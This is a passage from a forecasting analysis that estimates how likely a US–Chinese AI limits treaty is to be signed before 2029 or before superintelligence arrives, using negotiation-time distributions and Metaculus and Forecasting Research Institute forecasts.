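Assume that the September summit marked the alarm, which favours an early treaty, and that serious talks follow and succeed. Guest's distribution then gives a median signing date of September 2030 and a 9 per cent chance of signature before 2029. Including the 40 per cent chance of serious talks lowers the 9 per cent to about 4 per cent. In June, Metaculus gave a 9 per cent chance of a US–Chinese agreement on limits before 2029, more than twice as high. The difference may reflect informal agreements, which could satisfy the Metaculus question without years of talks.

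Forecasts of AI progress leave little time for a four-year process. In October 2025, members of Metaculus expected AI to be able to write programs that can program AI by April 2028, which is 16 months from now. They also expected about 32 months to pass between a first, weak form of general AI and superintelligence. If the alarm came on the first day of that period, Guest's distribution gives a 17 per cent chance that a treaty would be signed before the period ended, or 7 per cent once the chance of serious talks is included. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, experts expected AI to have a larger effect than they had a year earlier.

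Even Guest's most favourable average, 3.3 years with the inspection agreements excluded, would put a signature in the spring of 2030 if formal talks opened this month. The follow-up's estimate of a 40 per cent chance of enough time for a treaty depended on transformative AI being decades away. The chance would be much lower if transformative AI arrived when Metaculus members now expect it.
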